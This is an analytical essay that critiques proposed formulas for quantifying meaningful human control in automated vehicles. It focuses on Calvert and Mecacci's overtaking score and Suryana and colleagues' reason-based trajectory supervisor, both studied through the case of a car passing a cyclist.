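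Sun and colleagues instead try to estimate the driver's ability from how she steers and brakes in the first seconds. Their model has separate terms for how inaccurately she judges distances, how strongly she reacts to objects that approach fast, and how long she takes to act, and it updates all three as she drives. In tests with 41 drivers, it predicted more of the hazardous takeovers, and did so earlier, than versions that did not update. A car could use such an estimate to raise the driver's authority gradually as her ability returns. This works only if the automation can still drive safely in the meantime, but it may have requested the takeover because it can't.

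There is a good case for letting the driver overrule the automation. If the sensors have missed an obstacle, only the driver's steering can save the car, and a motor that stiffly holds the lane could kill her. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems*, conclude that whether the human must have final authority depends on the context, and they analyse cases in which the machine should take authority on its own initiative. This seems right, but someone then has to decide in advance in which contexts the driver has final authority.

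An engineer usually sets the division of authority long before the trip, by choosing a stiffness, a threshold or a time budget. Suppose the engineer chooses a budget of 7 seconds. A driver who needs 6 seconds to take over at 100 km/h then has one second, or 28 metres, in which to avoid a crash. The driver has full authority for that second, but if she is also fully responsible, her responsibility exceeds her ability. The engineer could have foreseen this from the published takeover times.

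## A single score for meaningful human control

In 2020, Calvert and Mecacci proposed a single number that a car's software could maximise. It combines whether the car serves anyone's reasons with whether anyone can answer for what it does, neither of which is measured by a rule for dividing steering authority. They describe it as a first way to quantify meaningful human control in traffic. Their example is a Level 4 car that has to overtake a cyclist on a city street.

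### What the score includes

Calvert and Mecacci first divide each condition into components. For tracking, they list the people whose reasons could influence the car and order those reasons on the proximity scale, from a driver's wish to take the next exit to the moral values behind traffic regulations.

Tracing has two main branches. The first is knowledge and capacity. Knowledge comes from formal training such as driving lessons, informal learning such as reading the manual, and experience on the road. Capacity depends on which of Michon's levels the task belongs to. The second branch is moral awareness, which requires a person to know the generally accepted values and accept moral and legal responsibility for what the car does.

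A formula that included all of this would be unworkable, so the score keeps a few components and assumes or omits the rest.

| Condition | Component | Treatment in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Shared moral reason not to cause an accident or frighten anyone | Safety score |
| Tracking | Driver's wish for a short trip | Duration score |
| Tracking | Operational reasons | Assumed to be met |
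| Tracking | Laws, norms and society's values | Omitted |
| Tracing | Knowledge | Number of encounters with a cyclist |
| Tracing | Capacity | Share of encounters that went badly |
| Tracing | Moral awareness | Assumed to be present |

### The equations

The score is a sum, and so is its tracking part:

- MHC = tracking + tracing
- tracking = R_safe + R_dur

R_safe is a reason score for safety, and R_dur is one for the driver's wish for a short trip. Safety depends on the car's speed and the room on either side of it:

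safety = [log(a₁·w_cyc/v) + log(a₂·w_line/v)] / b.

Here w_cyc is the sideways distance from the car to the cyclist, w_line is the distance from the car to the centre line, and v is the car's speed. The adjustable parameters a₁ and a₂ are both 1, and b is 5. R_safe is the result of this formula, with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. Calvert and Mecacci chose the logarithm because it changes quickly when the car is very close to something and slowly when it has plenty of room.

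The duration score falls as the car takes longer to pass:

R_dur = c₁/T^(1/c) + (1 − c₁)·(v₀ − |v − v₀|)/v₀.

T is the time taken to pass the cyclist, which grows while the car waits behind, and v₀ is the driver's preferred speed. With c = 3, the time term is inversely proportional to the cube root of T. With c₁ = 0.8, time has a weight of 80% and speed 20%. If the car's speed v equals v₀ and T is in seconds, R_dur is 1.0 after one second, 0.6 after eight seconds and 0.4 after a minute.

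Tracing is a product of knowledge and capacity:

- tracing = Kn·Cap
- Kn = d₁ + (1 − d₁)·(1 − 1/k^h)
- Cap = d₂ + (1 − d₂)·min(1 − q·n/k, 1)

Here k is the number of encounters so far and n is the number of bad ones, in which the cyclist moved into the path of the overtaking car. Knowledge starts at d₁ = 0.4 and rises towards 1. The exponent h determines how quickly, but Calvert and Mecacci do not report its value. If h is 1, knowledge is 0.4 at the first encounter, 0.7 at the second and 0.94 at the tenth. With the reported values d₂ = 0.5 and q = 2, the capacity formula simplifies to 1 − n/k, the share of encounters that were not bad.

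The car overtakes as soon as

2·Kn·Cap·R_safe > R_dur.

A car with more knowledge and capacity therefore needs less room to start overtaking. Waiting has the same effect, because it lowers R_dur. If Kn and Cap are both 1, the car needs a safety score above 0.5 to overtake after waiting one second, 0.3 after eight seconds and 0.2 after a minute. Impatience in human drivers doesn't justify building it into a car. *Reasons and principles for automated vehicle decisions*, which draws on interviews with 18 experts on automated vehicles, derives a different principle for overtaking cyclists: the safety of vulnerable road users comes before everything else.

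During each encounter, the software chooses the gap and speed that maximise tracking. It leaves tracing out of this calculation because knowledge and capacity change only between encounters. A bad experience lowers the car's capacity and adds one centimetre to its target gap for future encounters.

### Two hundred encounters with a cyclist

The simulation consists of 200 encounters, each lasting up to 60 seconds, with a time step of 0.1 seconds. The cyclist rides at 4 metres per second (14 km/h), and the car's desired speed is 12 metres per second (43 km/h). The lane is 1.2 metres wide after subtracting the widths of the car and the cyclist, so the model can treat both as points.

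On average, the cyclist rides about half a metre from the kerb, but he weaves from side to side:

sideways movement = 0.6·sin(−t/5) + 0.2·M,

where M is a random number between 0 and 1. The car sees only his present position. Once it decides to overtake, it carries out the manoeuvre "blindly", in the paper's own word, without checking again.

To pass, the car has to gain 12 metres on the cyclist, which covers a following distance of 5 metres, its own length of 5 metres and a buffer of 2 metres. Travelling 8 metres per second faster than the cyclist, it takes 1.5 seconds to do this. If t counts time steps, the cyclist can swerve 1.2 metres in that time, which is the whole width of the lane. Some bad experiences are therefore unavoidable. In each, the gap shrinks to zero, and a real car would hit the cyclist unless it took evasive action.

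This is also a failure of tracking, because a car that tracked the cyclist's safety would brake or steer away if he swerved halfway through the manoeuvre, and this car would not. The score reflects the failure only afterwards, as a reduction in capacity, which is part of tracing.

Calvert and Mecacci report that over the 200 encounters, bad experiences became rarer, the car overtook sooner and the total score rose. The car's speed stayed at the desired 12 metres per second. They write in their discussion that travel time increased, but this contradicts their results and is probably a slip.

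The rise in the score is weak evidence for the abstract's claim that the case "shows the validity of the developed approach". Knowledge increases with every encounter, whatever happens in it, and more knowledge makes the car overtake sooner, which raises the duration score too. The fall in bad experiences is more informative, because it also depends on how the cyclist moves.

### A car that never overtakes

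The reported parameter values cannot have produced these results. Suppose the car has 1.2 metres on each side, which is more room than the lane allows. At 12 metres per second, both ratios in the safety formula are 1.2/12 = 0.1. The natural logarithm of 0.1 is −2.3, so safety is −4.6/5 = −0.92, and R_safe is 0. (Logarithms to base 10 give −0.4, which also counts as 0.)

Driving more slowly does not help, because the two logarithms sum to more than zero only if w_cyc·w_line is greater than v². Even at the cyclist's speed of 4 metres per second, the car would need more than 4 metres on each side, and it has to go faster than the cyclist to pass.

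With R_safe at 0, the left side of the overtaking rule is 0, while the right side, R_dur, is always positive at the simulated speeds. The car would therefore follow the cyclist for the full 60 seconds in all 200 encounters. Because it would never overtake, it could never have a bad experience, but the published graphs show both overtaking and bad experiences.

The cause may be a mismatch of units. If the simulation measured gaps in centimetres and speed in metres per second, 60 centimetres on each side would give a safety score of 0.64. The car would then overtake after about 16 seconds at its first encounter and, if h is 1 and nothing has gone wrong, within a second by the tenth. These times match the reported pattern, but the explanation is only a guess. The waiting time also depends heavily on the 2 in the overtaking rule, which Calvert and Mecacci include to balance the variables and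 which has no physical meaning. They first state the rule without the 2, and the car would then wait 45 minutes at its first encounter.

On the same guess, an experienced car would require about 42 centimetres of clearance on each side after waiting one second, but only 20 after a minute.

The safety formula has another flaw that better parameter values would not remove. Adding two logarithms is the same as taking the logarithm of a product, so

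safety = log(a₁·a₂·w_cyc·w_line/v²) / b.

The two gaps affect the score only through their product. A car that passes 20 centimetres from the cyclist and 60 from the centre line gets the same score as one that passes 60 from the cyclist and 20 from the line. Raising a₁ raises both cars' scores equally, so it does not make the cyclist count for more than the line. That would require multiplying the cyclist's logarithm by a larger number than the line's.

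### Sum, product or minimum

Even if the formulas worked as intended, the total would be a sum, so a higher tracking score could make up for a lower tracing score. For example, suppose car A tracks safety and duration perfectly, for a tracking score of 2, but nobody can answer for it, so its tracing score is 0. Car B has a tracking score of 1 and a tracing score of 0.8. The sum ranks car A higher, at 2.0 against 1.8.

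But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make both conditions necessary, so in their theory car A is not under meaningful human control at all.

The sum also depends on an arbitrary difference in scale. Tracking can reach about 2 because it adds two reasons, while tracing cannot exceed 1. Calvert and Mecacci say they weight the two conditions equally, but tracking's larger range gives it about twice the influence. Halving tracking so that both conditions run from 0 to 1 gives car A 1.0 and car B 1.3, which reverses their ranking.

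Halving does not solve the underlying problem, since car A would still outscore a car with 0.5 for tracking and 0.4 for tracing. A product or a minimum would do better. The table adds car C, with 1.2 for tracking and 0.6 for tracing, and uses the halved tracking scores for the last two columns.

| Car | Tracking (0 to 2) | Tracing (0 to 1) | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
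| B | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| C | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.36 | 0.6 |

Both alternatives rank car A last, as the theory requires. Cars B and C have equal sums, but the product ranks B higher and the minimum ranks C higher.

Economists face the same choice when they combine health, income and other measures into an index of wellbeing. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a sum as fully compensatory, because a surplus in one part can offset any shortfall in another at a fixed rate. A minimum is non-compensatory, because nothing can offset the weakest part. The geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product, lies in between. The United Nations uses it for its Human Development Index.

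When the two scores are multiplied, the lower one falls, the more the other must rise to offset each further drop. If car B's tracing score fell from 0.8 to 0.4, its tracking score would have to rise from 0.5 to 1 to keep the product at 0.40. If tracing fell further, even perfect tracking could not make up for it. But the product rules out a car completely only when one score is exactly zero. A car with perfect tracking and a tracing score of 0.1 would still get 0.10, more than the 0.09 for a car with 0.3 on each.

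Taking the minimum of the two scores avoids this loophole, but it assumes that 0.6 for tracking is as good as 0.6 for tracing, and nobody has shown what that would mean. The product does not need this assumption, because doubling every tracking score doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged.

Calvert and Mecacci multiply knowledge by capacity because neither is of any use without the other. For example, a driver who cannot move or give instructions gains nothing from knowing how to drive. The same reasoning is a good argument for multiplying tracking by tracing, since control is not meaningful if either is missing.

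Adding safety and duration creates a similar problem within tracking. A car that passes dangerously but without delay, scoring 0 for safety and 0.9 for duration, gets a higher total than a car that scores 0.5 for safety and 0.3 for duration. People do trade some safety for time whenever they drive, but a fixed one-to-one exchange rate at every level of danger is much harder to defend. Some reasons may be incommensurable, meaning that there is no common unit in which to compare them. Incommensurability is a theme of *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* and a difficulty for any rule that adds reasons together.

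A designer can also set a separate minimum for each component. In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) score a state's control over a cyber weapon as a weighted sum of how well the state understands the weapon, can predict it and can override it, how much time it has to intervene, and how well it can audit the weapon afterwards. A weapon that scores 0.60 for override and perfectly on everything else gets a total of 0.88. This passes their illustrative threshold of 0.875, although that threshold assumes an override score of 0.93. Nayak and colleagues therefore check each component as well as the total.

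In *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025), an automated car reconsiders its path whenever the score for any one reason falls below a threshold.

### Who has the knowledge

The tracing score measures how often the car has met a cyclist and how often the encounter went badly. Tracing concerns what a person understands, so the score does not measure it. This is a more serious problem than including the score in a sum.

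Calvert and Mecacci attribute knowledge and capacity to "the vehicle/driver" without distinguishing between the two, but in the simulation only the car's control system gains experience. Two taxi companies could run identical cars with identical records. At one, an engineer studies every bad experience and has accepted responsibility for the overtaking software, while at the other nobody looks at the records. Their tracing scores would be the same, although only the first company has someone who can be held responsible for how the car drives.

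The score could even rise while tracing gets worse, because the formula would count a learning car's encounters as knowledge. After 200 encounters, the car may overtake very well for reasons its designers no longer understand, which is how Matthias's responsibility gap arises.

The result is even odder for a car that never overtakes. It has no bad experiences, so its capacity is 1, and its knowledge increases each time it meets a cyclist. After 200 encounters and more than three hours spent following cyclists, its tracing score is 0.997 if h is 1.

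Calvert and Mecacci include moral awareness in their list of components but omit it from the formula by assuming that the driver or the designers are aware of their role. This simplification is reasonable for studying overtaking, but it leaves out one of the main causes of responsibility gaps. It also makes adding the tracking and tracing scores look safer than it is. In the simulation, knowledge never falls below 0.4, so tracing can reach zero only if every encounter goes badly.

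A formula closer to the original condition would score each person separately and keep the best result:

tracing = the largest value of K_p·A_p for any person p,

where K_p is how well that person understands the car and A_p is how well they understand their own responsibility for it. Consider again the taxi company whose engineer knows about a flaw and whose manager accepts responsibility for sending the cars out. If the engineer has 0.9 for understanding and 0.1 for responsibility, her product is 0.09. If the manager has 0.2 and 0.9, his is 0.18. The company's tracing score is then only 0.18. Combining the engineer's understanding with the manager's sense of responsibility would give 0.81 and hide the gap between them.

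This formula requires information that a car's sensors cannot supply. In the simulator experiments reported in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026), driving data captured some aspects of tracking, but researchers could not infer tracing from behaviour alone. To estimate K_p and A_p, researchers would have to ask people what they know and what they think they are responsible for, or examine their training and job descriptions.

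### Arbitrary choices and relative scores

Calvert and Mecacci anticipate many of these objections. They call the sum and the equal weights arbitrary, and say that no evidence supports or contradicts them. They also say that they first assumed arbitrary parameter values, then adjusted them to make the model stable.

This is a fair defense of the weights, but not of adding the tracking and tracing scores together. Experiments may never show whether safety should count for 50% or 60% of tracking. But whether perfect tracking can make up for absent tracing depends on what meaningful human control means, which can be settled from the theory without any experiment.

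They also describe the overtaking case as a demonstration, not a method that a manufacturer should adopt, and invite other researchers to propose better formulas. The paper deserves credit for stating its assumptions openly enough for others to find the errors, since a verbal account of the same ideas would have been much harder to check. But a demonstration should at least run with the values it reports. Suryana and colleagues write that earlier work of this kind proposed variables without doing the empirical research to tie them to real driving. Calvert has since written that meaningful human control still lacks guidelines explicit enough to use in practice.

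In Calvert and Mecacci's view, meaningful human control comes in degrees and has no theoretical maximum, because people's values conflict and no car can satisfy all of them perfectly. The score therefore makes sense mainly in comparisons, such as whether control has increased over time. Similarly, one of the propositions Suryana defended with his doctoral thesis is that nobody will ever say that a system is "fully under meaningful human control".

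The formula does have a maximum of about 3, but this is consistent with their view if the maximum applies only to the reasons on the list. Adding a third reason, such as the cyclist's comfort, would raise the maximum to about 4 without making any car better. Two scores are therefore comparable only if they cover the same reasons, unless the formula averages instead of summing.

Calvert and Mecacci say that a modest aim would be to establish only relative values, for example whether one person is more aware of their role than another. But numbers that express only an order cannot meaningfully be added. If 0.8 means only "more than 0.6", then 8 and 6 would work equally well but give different totals. This is why halving the tracking scores put car B ahead of car A.

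Regulators could set a threshold for control even if control is a matter of degree, just as the law limits drivers' blood alcohol levels. They could set one threshold for tracking and another for tracing, and require a car to meet both.

A relative score could still help an engineer comparing two versions of the same software. If the new version does better on both tracking and tracing, the sum, the product and the minimum all rank it higher, so the engineer does not have to choose among them. If it does better on one and worse on the other, the ranking may depend on the formula. The engineer then needs to see both scores, because the combined score would not show that one had fallen.

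## Building human reasons into trajectory planning

A planner can treat each reason as a separate requirement instead of adding them together, so that a shorter trip cannot make up for frightening a cyclist. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues took this approach in 2025 and tested it on a simulated car behind a cyclist.

### Costs, constraints and ethics

A trajectory specifies where the car will be at each moment. Planning software compares possible trajectories using costs and constraints. A large enough benefit can outweigh a cost, but a constraint rules a trajectory out whatever its benefits. If a planner adds a cost of 5 points for each metre over the centre line and 1 point for each second of delay, it will move one metre over the line to pass a cyclist when that saves more than five seconds. If staying in the lane is a constraint instead, the planner will keep the car behind the cyclist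 however long the delay.

Engineers have used both constraints and costs to build moral ideas into cars. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) describe two examples in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*. Thornton and colleagues (2016) based a planner on deontological reasoning, which judges an action by rules and duties. Geisslinger and colleagues (2023) used risk and cost functions that combine several ethical considerations. Constraints roughly correspond to duties and costs to the weighing of consequences, but an engineer can also put a constraint on a consequence, such as the risk of injury.

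Kirchmair and Paulo criticised such planners for a lack of transparency about how engineers had selected the ethical principles, how the software settled conflicts between them, and whether the results fitted the law and public expectations. Suryana makes a similar criticism in his 2026 dissertation and proposes attaching each score to the party whose reason it represents, so that an observer can see who loses when the car acts.

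### A score for each party

The simulated car meets a slow cyclist on a narrow two-way road where the rules forbid it to use the other lane. The policymaker wants cars to keep to their lane, the cyclist wants to be safe and comfortable, and the driver wants to arrive soon. Each party gets a score between 0 and 1:

- policymaker = e^(−0.2·x)
- cyclist = e^(−0.2·(8 − d)) · e^(−0.2·(s − 5))
- driver = e^(−0.2·(t − 10))

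Here x is how far the car is over the centre line and d is its distance from the cyclist, both in metres. The car has spent a total of s seconds within 8 metres of the cyclist and t seconds within 12 metres. Each factor counts as 1 until the car passes the limit in it. The factor with s also returns to 1 whenever the car is more than 8 metres from the cyclist, and the factor with t does so when the car is more than 12 metres away.

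If the car has spent six seconds close behind the cyclist and is now 7 metres away, both of the cyclist's factors are e^(−0.2), or 0.82, so the cyclist's score is 0.67. (The supervision paper prints the distance factor with the wrong sign, which would give 2.2 at a distance of four metres. The evaluation paper by Suryana and colleagues has it right.)

Every score must stay at 0.7 or above. Since e^(−0.2·z) falls to 0.7 when z is 1.78, each factor reaches the threshold 1.78 metres or seconds past its limit.

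| Party | Reason | Score starts to fall | Factor reaches 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policymaker | Cars keep to their lane | At the centre line | 1.8 m over the line |
| Cyclist | Safety | 8 m from the car | 6.2 m from the car |
| Cyclist | Comfort | After 5 s within 8 m | After 6.8 s |
| Driver | Short trip | After 10 s within 12 m | After 11.8 s |

Using 0.2 everywhere treats one more metre over the centre line as exactly as bad for the policymaker as one more second of waiting is for the driver. The uniform value looks neutral, but nobody has argued that these are equally bad.

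Suryana and colleagues took the limits from research on cyclists and drivers, including a field test of an automated vehicle with cyclists. Their argument for the exponential shape is weaker. They cite Tversky and Kahneman's finding that people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, and infer that a behaviour quickly becomes unacceptable once it passes a threshold. But how people weigh probabilities is little evidence of how fast someone loses patience behind a bicycle. Suryana acknowledges in the dissertation that experiments are still needed to find realistic shapes for the scores.

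### Search, control and supervision

Formally, the car has to find the cheapest sequence of steering and acceleration commands that avoids collisions and keeps every party's score at or above its threshold. The software does not solve this problem directly. It divides the work among three components:

1. A path search finds a way to the goal. It uses A*, an algorithm that builds paths out of short precomputed manoeuvres and always extends the path with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated cost to come. The cost of a path is a weighted sum of its length, its lack of smoothness, its closeness to obstacles and its use of areas that traffic rules prohibit.
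2. A model predictive controller follows the path. It uses the bicycle model to predict the car's motion over a short period, chooses the steering and acceleration that best keep to the path without abrupt changes, and repeats the calculation at the next time step.
3. A supervisor calculates the reason scores at every time step. If any score falls below 0.7, it orders a new path search.

A new search would probably return much the same path if nothing changed, so the planner can temporarily reduce the weight on prohibited areas. Suppose overtaking uses 1 unit of prohibited area and reduces obstacle cost by 10 units. The car stays behind the cyclist if the weight is 100 and overtakes if it is 1.

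This design lets a developer add the supervisor to an existing planner and controller without rebuilding either. But the supervisor only detects that something is wrong. It does not check that the new path satisfies every party, and Suryana and colleagues leave the choice among alternative paths to later work.

### Thirty-five seconds or eighteen

Without the supervisor, the car followed the cyclist to the goal in 35 seconds, repeatedly slowing down and speeding up. The policymaker's score stayed at 1. The cyclist's score went up and down with the distance but declined overall. The driver's score began to fall at ten seconds and ended near zero.

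With the supervisor, the car behaved the same way for the first 11 seconds. At 11.5 seconds, the supervisor detected that the driver's score had fallen below 0.7. The planner found a path through the other lane, and the car reached the goal after 18 seconds. The cyclist's and policymaker's scores dipped during the manoeuvre, and all three scores then returned to 1.

The published settings nearly reproduce this. If the car was within 12 metres of the cyclist from the start, the driver's score after 35 seconds would be e^(−5), or 0.007, as reported. But it would be 0.74 after 11.5 seconds and could not fall below 0.7 before 11.8 seconds. Rounding or a slightly different setting could explain the 0.3-second discrepancy, which doesn't affect the result.

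The comparison shows less about human reasons than it seems to. The second car was 17 seconds faster because its planner allowed it to cross the centre line, and a simple timer that permitted crossing after 12 seconds would have done just as well. However, the scores also record why the car crossed, so an investigator could see that the driver's delay triggered the manoeuvre. Neither a timer nor a single total cost would show this.

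### What the thresholds permit

In the evaluation paper, the road is 7 metres wide, so the middle of the oncoming lane is 1.75 metres over the centre line. A car there has a policymaker score of 0.705. It could drive there for its whole trip without alerting the supervisor, because the score doesn't depend on how long the car stays there or on oncoming traffic.

The cyclist's threshold, by contrast, is too strict. A car passing two metres from the cyclist scores 0.30, and it would have to stay 6.2 metres away to reach the required 0.7. A 7-metre road has no room for that, so every possible overtaking manoeuvre breaks the requirement. To permit a two-metre gap, the cyclist's threshold would have to be about 0.3. The formal problem allows a different threshold for each party, but the simulation uses 0.7 for all of them.

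A car can also fully satisfy all three scores by staying behind the cyclist. If it follows at a distance of 13 metres, it is in its own lane, more than 8 metres from the cyclist and beyond the 12 metres that matter for the driver's score, so all three scores stay at exactly 1 however long it follows. On a road with a 30 km/h limit, a driver stuck behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h loses 50 seconds every minute, but the driver's score measures time spent close to the cyclist instead of time lost.

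The timers add up all the time spent close to cyclists, and neither paper describes a reset. This causes a problem when the car meets a second cyclist. If a driver has already waited 12 seconds behind the first, the driver's score would be below 0.7 as soon as the car came within 12 metres of the second, and the planner could steer the car across the line at once.

An engineer could fix each of these faults. Suryana and colleagues present the equations as adjustable examples and warn that a low threshold delays intervention, while a high one causes too much replanning. But adjusting the threshold would not help the driver 13 metres behind the cyclist, because the score measures the wrong thing.

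### Choosing among four trajectories

The evaluation paper takes up the question that the supervisor leaves open, which is how to choose a new trajectory. Suryana and colleagues adapted their scenario from a real case in which a Tesla stayed behind a cyclist on a no-passing road. They compared four trajectories for a car on an otherwise empty road:

| Trajectory | What the car does | Whose reasons it favours |
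|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overtakes with a small gap | Driver |
| 2 | Overtakes with a medium gap | Driver and cyclist, with some regard for the policymaker |
| 3 | Overtakes with a large gap, far into the other lane | Cyclist and driver |
| 4 | Stays behind | Policymaker |

The calculation starts with a score for each reason at each time step and averages it over the trajectory, which gives F. It then combines the reasons of each party, and finally the parties:

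S = B · Σᵢ wᵢ · Σ_b α_ib · F_ib.

The weight wᵢ is the importance of party i, and α_ib is the importance of reason b to that party. Each set of weights adds up to 1. In the simulation each party has only one reason, so α is 1. The factor B, which Suryana and colleagues call the balance function, is meant to discourage ignoring any party.

When the driver, cyclist and policymaker were weighted equally, the small-gap overtake scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. With unequal weights, the small-gap overtake scored highest when the driver had the most weight, the large-gap overtake when the cyclist did, and staying behind when the policymaker did. Near the boundaries between these ranges of weights, a slight change in the weights switched the car from one manoeuvre to another.

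The paper describes no weights for which the medium gap wins outright, even though it looks like the natural compromise. In a weighted sum, a compromise often scores lower than a one-sided option. Suppose one option scores 1 for the cyclist and 0 for the policymaker, a second scores 0 and 1, and a third scores 0.45 for both. With any weights that sum to 1, one of the first two gets at least 0.5 and beats the third, although only the third gives both parties something.

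### Why the smallest gap wins

Trajectory 1 ranks first with equal weights, although the paper describes it as showing limited concern for the cyclist. Averaging over time probably explains much of this, because being very close to a car is dangerous but lasts only a short time.

Suppose that the car passes at 30 km/h without first following the cyclist, who rides at 5 km/h in the middle of the lane, and that the software averages the cyclist's score over 20 seconds. The car is within 8 metres of the cyclist for only 2.3 seconds. With a gap of one metre, the score drops to 0.25 at the closest point but averages 0.944. With a gap of two metres, it drops to 0.30 and averages 0.948, so doubling the gap raises the average by 0.004.

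To leave the extra metre, the car's centre has to move from about 0.5 to 1.5 metres over the centre line. If it stays there for three seconds, the policymaker's average falls by 0.025, from 0.986 to 0.961. The driver's score does not change. The smaller gap therefore scores higher overall unless the cyclist's weight is almost six times the policymaker's.

Even a car that touched the cyclist would score 0.20 at that moment, not 0. The planner's collision avoidance should exclude such a trajectory, but it might still allow a pass close enough to frighten the cyclist.

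Software could instead score each trajectory by the worst moment of its worst-off party. The wider pass would then score higher, 0.30 to 0.25. In the dissertation, Suryana allows for other ways of combining the scores from each moment of a trajectory, but his simulation uses the average.

### The balance function

The balance function compares the weights with an ideal distribution, normally equal shares. For three parties it is

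B = (1 − D/0.577) · m,

where D is the root-mean-square difference between the weights and one third, and m is the smallest weight divided by one third. The number 0.577 is the square root of the sum of the squared ideal weights. With equal weights, B is 1.

For weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, D is 0.189 and m is 0.6, so B is 0.404. Both the evaluation paper and the dissertation give 0.487, which equals (1 − 0.189) · 0.6, so the calculation seems to have left out dividing D by 0.577.

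Neither the slip nor the balance function, B, affects the car's choice. B depends only on the weights, so for any given weights it multiplies the scores of all four trajectories by the same number. If two trajectories score 0.9 and 0.8 before the multiplication, a B of 0.404 turns these into 0.36 and 0.32, and the first still ranks higher.

Suryana and colleagues suggest that designers who want strict obedience to traffic rules may sometimes have to change the balance function, B, as well as the weights. Under their formula this cannot work, because no positive value of B changes the ranking of the trajectories. A cyclist with a weight of 0.001 has almost no influence, whatever the positive value of B. If the weight is exactly zero, B is also zero, so all four trajectories score zero and the software has no basis for choosing. A minimum weight for every party, such as 0.2, would protect the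 cyclist better.

B could still be useful for comparing carmakers, because a regulator could use a low value to spot a lopsided set of weights. Suryana and colleagues also hope that a regulator could infer a car's weights from its choice without seeing the source code, but this would give only a rough answer. In the passing example, the choice of the smaller gap would show only that the cyclist counted less than about six times as much as the policymaker.

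### Asking the experts

The formulas represent three reasons, but many others might matter. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) asked specialists what an automated vehicle should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. They contacted 35 people through their professional networks and referrals, and 18 agreed to an online interview. Twelve were academics and six worked in industry. Their fields included motion planning, vehicle safety, ethics, law and traffic psychology, and most of them worked in the Netherlands, the United States or Britain.

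The researchers sorted the answers into thirteen categories of reasons. Besides safety, efficiency and obeying the law, these included cutting emissions, treating people fairly, adapting to local customs, driving smoothly and giving the driver enough warning before a takeover. A reason could apply at several levels of the driving task. Efficiency, for example, might mean choosing a fast route or avoiding hesitation that frustrates other drivers.

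The experts then watched a video of an automated car behind a cyclist. The passenger has an important meeting, and solid double yellow lines forbid overtaking. The other lane is empty for the moment, but no safe passing zone is in sight. Some experts expected the car to stay behind because of its programming. Others expected it to overtake, several of them because they thought the human would lose patience and take over.

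Only one of the 18 experts said explicitly that the car should stay behind, and that expert was also the only specialist in automated vehicle law. Several others said it should overtake. Knowing that safety matters most does not settle what the car should do, because one expert considered overtaking risky and another thought holding up traffic was.

Suryana reports in the dissertation that, of the three parties, twelve experts ranked the cyclist first and five the policymakers. Nobody ranked the passenger first, and ten ranked the passenger last. One expert refused to rank them, arguing that legal and safety obligations, rather than preferences, should decide the matter.

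This is useful evidence that informed people do not regard the three parties as equals, but it is not enough to set the weights, because a ranking doesn't show how much more one party matters than another. If first place counts for three points, second for two and third for one, the cyclist gets a weight of 0.45, the policymaker 0.31 and the passenger 0.24. With these weights, the one-metre gap still scores better than the two-metre gap in the passing example. A planner would follow the experts' priorities more closely if it first ruled out trajectories without a minimum gap for the cyclist and then compared the rest.

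The dissertation's conclusions also state that the safety of vulnerable road users, such as cyclists, "consistently received the highest weight" in the trajectory evaluation. But the simulation's main result comes from equal weights, so the statement describes the interviews better than the software.

### Who may choose the numbers

Suryana does not think regulators should adopt the scores yet. In his view, choosing the parties, weights and thresholds requires moral judgement and expert oversight, and official use would need standards, large-scale testing and agreement among institutions. He also notes that his experts do not represent the public. He suggests discrete choice modelling, which uses people's choices between options to infer how much each consideration matters to them.

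Public surveys would be a good source for some of the numbers, such as how much delay passengers will accept for a smoother ride. They are less suitable for setting a minimum level of safety for the cyclist, because in a country where most adults drive and few cycle, a majority could give cyclists a low weight and impose the danger on them. A road authority with a duty to protect all road users is better placed to set that minimum. The passenger has the weakest claim to set it, because the passenger would save time by putting the cyclist at risk.

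The tracing condition fails if the person who chooses the numbers does not understand them. A manager might approve a threshold of 0.7 for every party because it sounds strict and fair. She will not know that it lets the car drive down the middle of the oncoming lane unless someone has worked out how the car would drive under that threshold. The dissertation does little to prevent this, because Suryana builds only tracking into the planner and examines tracing afterwards, through interviews and driving experiments.

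### Breaking a traffic rule to save time

The researchers' position on breaking traffic rules became stricter between 2025 and 2026. In the expert study, Suryana and colleagues concluded that a car should obey the law by default, but could favour a practical solution if safety did not suffer and strict obedience would reduce comfort or efficiency or harm the environment. In the dissertation, Suryana adds that any deviation should serve "the greater public good rather than the convenience of the AV's occupants alone".

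Judging by the scores, the simulated overtake does not meet this later standard, because the driver's impatience triggered it. The cyclist may also have disliked having a car close behind, but the car could have lawfully fixed that by dropping back. A queue of ten cars behind would make a better case for overtaking because the delay would affect many people, but the three-party model has no score for them.

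Human drivers sometimes break rules for good reasons, and Suryana and colleagues give the example of a driver who mounts the kerb to let an emergency vehicle pass. They do not endorse the illegal overtake that their software ranks first, but say it shows a tension between the rules and other reasons. The two manoeuvres benefit different people. They also differ in scale, because a carmaker that programs a manoeuvre decides for every car it sells rather than for one car on one occasion.

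One argument for the overtake is that the policymaker cares about safety and the line is only a means to it. This is a good point, but it also counts against the policymaker's score, which measures only the distance over the line. One British expert in the interviews said that UK law allows drivers to overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 miles per hour. The cyclist in the evaluation paper rides at about 3 miles per hour, so by that account the manoeuvre would be legal in Britain, but the policymaker's score would still fall by the same amount.

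A score closer to the policymaker's reason would depend on how much clear road the car can detect. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 km/h and must gain 20 metres on the cyclist. This takes 2.9 seconds, in which the car covers 24 metres and an oncoming car at the same speed covers another 24. The overtaking car therefore needs at least 48 metres of clear road, and more if it first has to speed up. If a bend limits its sensors to 40 metres, overtaking is dangerous even if the car barely crosses the line.

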